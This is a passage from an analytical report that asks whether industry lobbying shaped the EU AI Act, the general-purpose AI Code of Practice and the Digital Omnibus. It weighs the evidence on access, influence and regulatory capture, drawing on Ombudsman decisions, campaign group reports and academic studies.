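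Anjinho was not satisfied at first. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman thanked the Commission for its detailed response but wrote that important questions about transparency remained. The Court had not decided whether the public interest might also require releasing minutes and participant lists, so Anjinho asked for a meeting to discuss what the Commission could legally demand of the standards bodies.

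The decision followed on 25 November 2026. Anjinho found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). The Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to increase civil society's participation. Anjinho still encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more openness and made several suggestions. The Ombudsman's press notice two days later was headlined *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

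The Commission can fairly cite the decision in defence of its own conduct. The decision does less to answer the charge of industry dominance, because the Ombudsman judged how the Commission supervises the standards bodies, not who sits on their committee.

### The Commission's record on consultation

The Commission also has general rules on consultation, the Better Regulation guidelines, which should ensure that it prepares laws in an evidence-based, transparent and inclusive way. The guidelines allow some flexibility, but the European Ombudsman has written that the Commission should always justify departing from them.

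In November 2025 Anjinho found maladministration in the European Commission's handling of Omnibus I, a package it adopted in February 2025 to simplify the rules on companies' sustainability reporting and due diligence. According to MLex's *EU commission mishandled urgent sustainability simplification rules, Ombudswoman says* (2025), she reached this finding because the Commission had not justified the urgency and had not been open about deviating from its rules. It had also given its own departments less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the proposals. Anjinho examined the package alongside two other hurried proposals, on farm policy and migrant smuggling, and EU Reporter quotes the conclusion that the Commission "did not carry out certain parts of its own Better Regulation rules".

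The three cases show that the Commission sometimes skips its own procedures when it is in a hurry, so the guidelines alone are weak evidence that any particular consultation was open. This matters most for the Digital Omnibus, which is also a simplification package, though the Ombudsman's findings did not cover it. None of the three cases was about AI, so they are not evidence that the Commission consulted badly on the AI Act or the Code.

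In its February 2026 reply to the criticism, the Commission accepted that it should record and explain exemptions from its usual rules in urgent cases (The Brussels Times, *Ombudsman accuses EU Commission of cutting corners in urgent law-making*, 2026). It also said it would consider ways to be more transparent as it revises those rules.

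## Did the access change the rules, and is that regulatory capture?

Arguments about AI lobbying often merge three claims: that companies had more access than others, that their access changed the rules, and that the changed rules harm the public. The meeting counts and the provider workshops support only the first. Establishing regulatory capture requires evidence for all three.

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry's influence on policymakers. Companies could capture a rule without having more meetings than anyone else, for example by hiring a former minister. But the campaign groups argue that privileged access led to capture, so their case depends on all three claims.

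Much successful lobbying does not meet this test. If a company persuades officials to drop a duty that nobody could carry out, it has changed the text without harming the public. Wei and colleagues consider some industry participation desirable because regulators need the expertise. A rival view of lobbying goes further, treating it mainly as a source of information that officials use while allowing for the lobbyist's interests.

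There is some evidence on who supplies the information, though it comes from the United States. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 potential AI regulations. Among comments of the same length, those from businesses contained less evidence, while those from universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. This somewhat weakens the case for relying on industry, but a company's most useful knowledge may be about its own unreleased models, for which it has nothing to cite. The study also repeats the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule matching one group's wishes does not by itself establish capture.

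Some researchers use "capture" more loosely. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, identified 27 patterns of corporate capture and found 249 cases in 100 news articles about the AI Act trilogues and three AI summits. One of the most common patterns was the argument that regulation stifles innovation. A company can make that argument without changing the rules, so the 249 cases are better read as uses of a tactic than as rules captured.

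### Foundation models in the AI Act talks

In June 2023 the Parliament proposed duties for providers of "foundation models", the negotiators' term at the time for general-purpose AI models. They would have had to show the authorities the foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Providers of generative models such as ChatGPT would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. By October the negotiators were considering a top tier with stricter duties, including regular checks by independent auditors.

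The companies opposed most of this. In papers that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained, Google asked the negotiators to reject the top tier, and Microsoft wanted to remove references to independent experts. Microsoft also adapted its position to the tiered approach in a paper dated 13 October, four days before the press reported it, so the company probably had a source in the talks.

The December deal deleted most of the binding duties that the Parliament had proposed, including the fundamental rights checks, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. It left most models with transparency rules and put heavier duties only on models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The group thought GPT-4 was the only model above that threshold at the time. Google, Microsoft and Meta had all opposed copyright disclosure, but the Act still requires every provider to have a copyright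 policy and to publish a summary of its training content.

The text therefore moved a long way towards what the companies wanted, but it is much less clear that their meetings with the Commission were the reason. Corporate Europe Observatory itself writes that two European start-ups, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, "tipped the scales" through their own governments.

Mistral's main lobbyist was Cédric O, a former French state secretary for digital affairs. President Macron invited Mistral and another start-up, Dust, to dinner, and Dust's founder later wrote on Twitter that within a week Macron had made an announcement based on the founder's advice. Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. It argued that the law should regulate the uses of AI models rather than the models themselves, and the German government adopted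 the argument. That autumn, France, Germany and Italy reportedly opposed any regulation of foundation models, and the Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting.

Even if the Commission's meetings in 2023 had been balanced, the start-ups would still have had the same influence in Paris and Berlin. Both governments hoped for a national AI champion, so it is hard to tell whether the start-ups changed their minds or gave them arguments for what they already wanted. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023) examined 505 submissions to the Commission's 2020 consultation on AI in *AI Regulation in the European Union*. Businesses wanted laxer rules than other organisations did, and the gap was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors. Governments in those countries may well have come under more pressure, though the study did not look at governments.

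After Microsoft's €15 million investment in Mistral was announced in February 2024, Green members of the Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft's lobbying. The timing is a reason to ask, but the investment came after the political deal on the AI Act and doesn't prove that the companies were already working together during the negotiations.

The exemption from the rules on high-risk systems, which cover AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring, education and law enforcement, is a better example of influence through the Commission. The original proposal treated every system in the listed areas as high-risk, and Uber, Snap and Spotify complained to the Commission. During the trilogues, the Commission suggested conditions under which providers could decide for themselves that a system posed no significant risk. The Parliament's legal service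 objected that this gave providers too much room, but the negotiators agreed to it in principle, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. The Parliament had already included an opt-out in its own position, however, so even here the Commission was not the first to give way.

The AI Act passed with binding duties, which counts against the idea that industry controlled the outcome. But this is fairly weak evidence, because few companies were asking for no law at all. Tallberg and colleagues found that businesses also supported a variety of mandatory requirements.

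### The drafts of the Code

The second draft of the Code of Practice distinguished "systemic risks", which providers of the most advanced models had to assess and mitigate, from additional risks that they only had to consider. Google and Microsoft sent papers to member states arguing, in identical words, that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" belonged among the additional risks. The third draft moved it there. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, that draft also softened several copyright measures that the companies had opposed.

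Some of these changes lasted and others did not:

| Issue | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Mandatory risk | Optional risk | Not among the four risks that providers must always assess |
| Copyright in datasets from third parties | Due diligence | "Reasonable efforts" to obtain information | No separate measure |
| Output that infringes copyright | Prohibition on infringing uses | "Reasonable efforts" to mitigate the risk | Proportionate safeguards to prevent it |

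The four risks in the final Code are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Providers must still consider whether a model creates other systemic risks, including to fundamental rights, but much depends on their own judgement. Google and Microsoft therefore got a specific change on discrimination that survived in the final Code. The final wording on datasets suited them even better than the third draft's, while the wording on infringing output became firmer again.

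The discrimination change is stronger evidence of influence than a general similarity of views, because the request was precise and came before the change. The identical wording proves that the two companies coordinated, but it doesn't prove that the drafters acted on their request. The drafters may also have had a legal reason. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much simpler systems can discriminate too. But the same definition expressly mentions harm to fundamental rights, so the Act did not require the drafters to downgrade discrimination.

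Because the Code was voluntary, model providers would also have had leverage over the drafters even if every participant had received the same access. Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its participation. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Code would be "a joke" if the providers refused to sign, so the drafters wanted to give them enough to secure their signatures. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) judges that industry shaped the Code to a significant extent, and notes that the Code leaves providers considerable discretion over how they comply.

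The American government was pressing in the same direction. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris that European regulation could "kill" AI, and the Trump administration threatened tariffs in response to fines and taxes on American technology companies. Virkkunen promised that month that the Code would create no "extra burden". The third draft followed in March, so this pressure could have contributed to it. A later letter from the US mission to the EU, which Bloomberg reported at the end of April, could have affected only the final version. The campaign groups regard the American government as another channel for the companies' lobbying. That is partly right, but a threat of tariffs would have put pressure on the Commission no matter who had asked for it.

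Industry was unhappy with the result. CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025), a statement from a trade association for large technology companies, called the burden disproportionate and said the copyright section "has worsened". It objected to a complaints procedure, requirements for search engines and plans for new ways to opt out of AI training. Meta refused to sign. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI signed, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

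The campaign groups reply that companies can weaken a rule without getting rid of it. They claimed that Big Tech had secured a much weaker Code than there might otherwise have been, and CCIA's complaint is compatible with that. A trade association loses nothing by complaining, and it may gain something in the next round. Meta's refusal is stronger evidence, because it suggests that the final Code still required commitments a large provider was unwilling to make. Its competitors' signatures suggest that most providers could accept those requirements. Industry therefore quite likely got some of what it wanted, but probably not all.

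### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025. Two months later, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026) compared eight of the proposal's changes with companies' lobbying papers. Five concerned data protection and privacy, and three the AI Act. According to The Good Lobby (2026), seven of the eight closely matched Big Tech's positions. The exception would allow more automated decisions about people, a change that *Article by article* attributes mainly to insurers.

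Some of the matches are close. Google, for instance, asked for websites to be able to measure their audiences without users' consent, and the proposal contains such an exemption. The match is much looser on people's right to see the data a company holds about them. Google wanted companies to be able to refuse requests that took "disproportionate effort", whereas the Commission's text targets people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. The German government had also pushed for limits on such requests.

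The figure of seven out of eight does not measure how often lobbying succeeds, because the two groups chose which changes to compare and did not count the demands that the Commission had rejected. Some of the matched demands also went further than the proposal. The trade association DigitalEurope, for example, wanted to abolish the registration of AI systems altogether, while the Commission proposed deleting one registration duty. Companies and their associations also submit so many papers that most proposals to loosen digital rules would probably match one of them.

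Von der Leyen's promise to make Europe more competitive is a good alternative explanation for the package as a whole, and it is the one given in *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) by the Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank. The Commission wants to cut administrative burdens by 25% for all businesses and 35% for smaller ones by 2030. In 2025 it proposed ten packages of cuts, on subjects from the environment to defence, and Big Tech can hardly have been behind all of them. The competitiveness agenda explains why the Commission wanted to cut something in digital law, but lobbying may still have affected what it chose to cut.

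The European Commission does not mention lobbying in its explanation of the changes. Its proposal on the AI Act cites competitiveness and lighter burdens, and says the Commission will maintain the highest standards in promoting the EU's values. The Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment, on the grounds that the changes were targeted and technical. The Jacques Delors Centre disputes that description because the package would narrow the definition of personal data and postpone safeguards that the EU had only recently agreed. Without an assessment, the Commission has no published comparison of options to show why it chose these ones, which makes the lobbying charge harder to rebut.

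The AI part became law in July 2026, as the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The Parliament had approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The three AI Act changes in the campaign groups' comparison fared differently:

| Issue | Industry request | Commission proposal | Final law |
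|---|---|---|---|
| Start of high-risk duties | At least 12 months after standards are ready | When standards are ready, by August 2028 at the latest | 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Registering systems that providers exempt from the high-risk rules | No registration | No registration | Registration with less information |
| Sensitive data to detect and correct bias | Allow for all AI systems and models | Allow for all AI systems and models | Allow where "strictly necessary", with safeguards |

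Companies got the delay they wanted, but the new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if the standards are late again. The law's stated reason for the delay is that the standards and the national authorities were not ready for the original date of August 2026, which does not depend on lobbying.

Industry lost most clearly on registration. Microsoft had argued in 2023 that providers should assess their systems internally and show the assessment to authorities only on request. The Commission's proposal would have come close to that, but the Parliament and the Council kept the public register. In *Digital Omnibus Moves Forward, Trampling Fundamental Rights*, written for the campaign group Liberties, Naranjo and Day (2026) acknowledged that the duty to register "was largely saved". Lawmakers also added a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their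 consent.

The data protection part has moved more slowly. In May 2026 Naranjo and Day reported that the Parliament was only about to start discussing it in earnest. In their view, the Council was defending the core of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, while the Parliament seemed more willing to weaken it. Five of the eight changes in the comparison belong to this part, so even where they match the Commission's proposal, they may not appear in the final law.

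### Did the changes harm the public?

Harm is the hardest part of the capture charge to establish, partly because people disagree about what the rules are for. The 17 policy experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the interviews, but the experts also named innovation and competitiveness. Someone who thinks Europe urgently needs its own AI companies could see the lighter duties on foundation models as a gain for the public.

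The proposal to end registration would have been the best candidate for regulatory capture. The Commission estimated that it would save €100 per company, or €148,500 a year in total, but the public would have lost its only easy way to find out which of their systems providers had exempted from the rules. It is hard to see who would have benefited except the providers. But the proposal did not become law, so it was at most a failed attempt at capture.

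Discrimination is the strongest remaining case. The AI Act deals with it at a later stage, when someone uses a model in a system for hiring or lending, so one can argue that the Code need not cover it. That argument is weaker for now because the duties on those systems will start 16 months later than planned. Ordinary anti-discrimination law applies in the meantime, but a rejected applicant may never learn that an AI system was biased. How much harm this causes will depend on how many providers test for discrimination anyway.

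The delay itself is harder to judge. It leaves people without the Act's protections for longer, but enforcing the duties without standards or functioning authorities could have been expensive and achieved little. The high-risk duties have never applied, so there is no record of what they would have prevented.

Wei and colleagues warn that accusations of capture can be premature while a debate is ongoing. They were writing about the United States, where most of their interviewees did not think industry had captured AI policy, though many worried about its influence. The same caution seems right for the EU. Industry very probably influenced the AI Act and the Code, and the treatment of discrimination may prove to be capture. But nobody has yet shown that the public is worse off overall.
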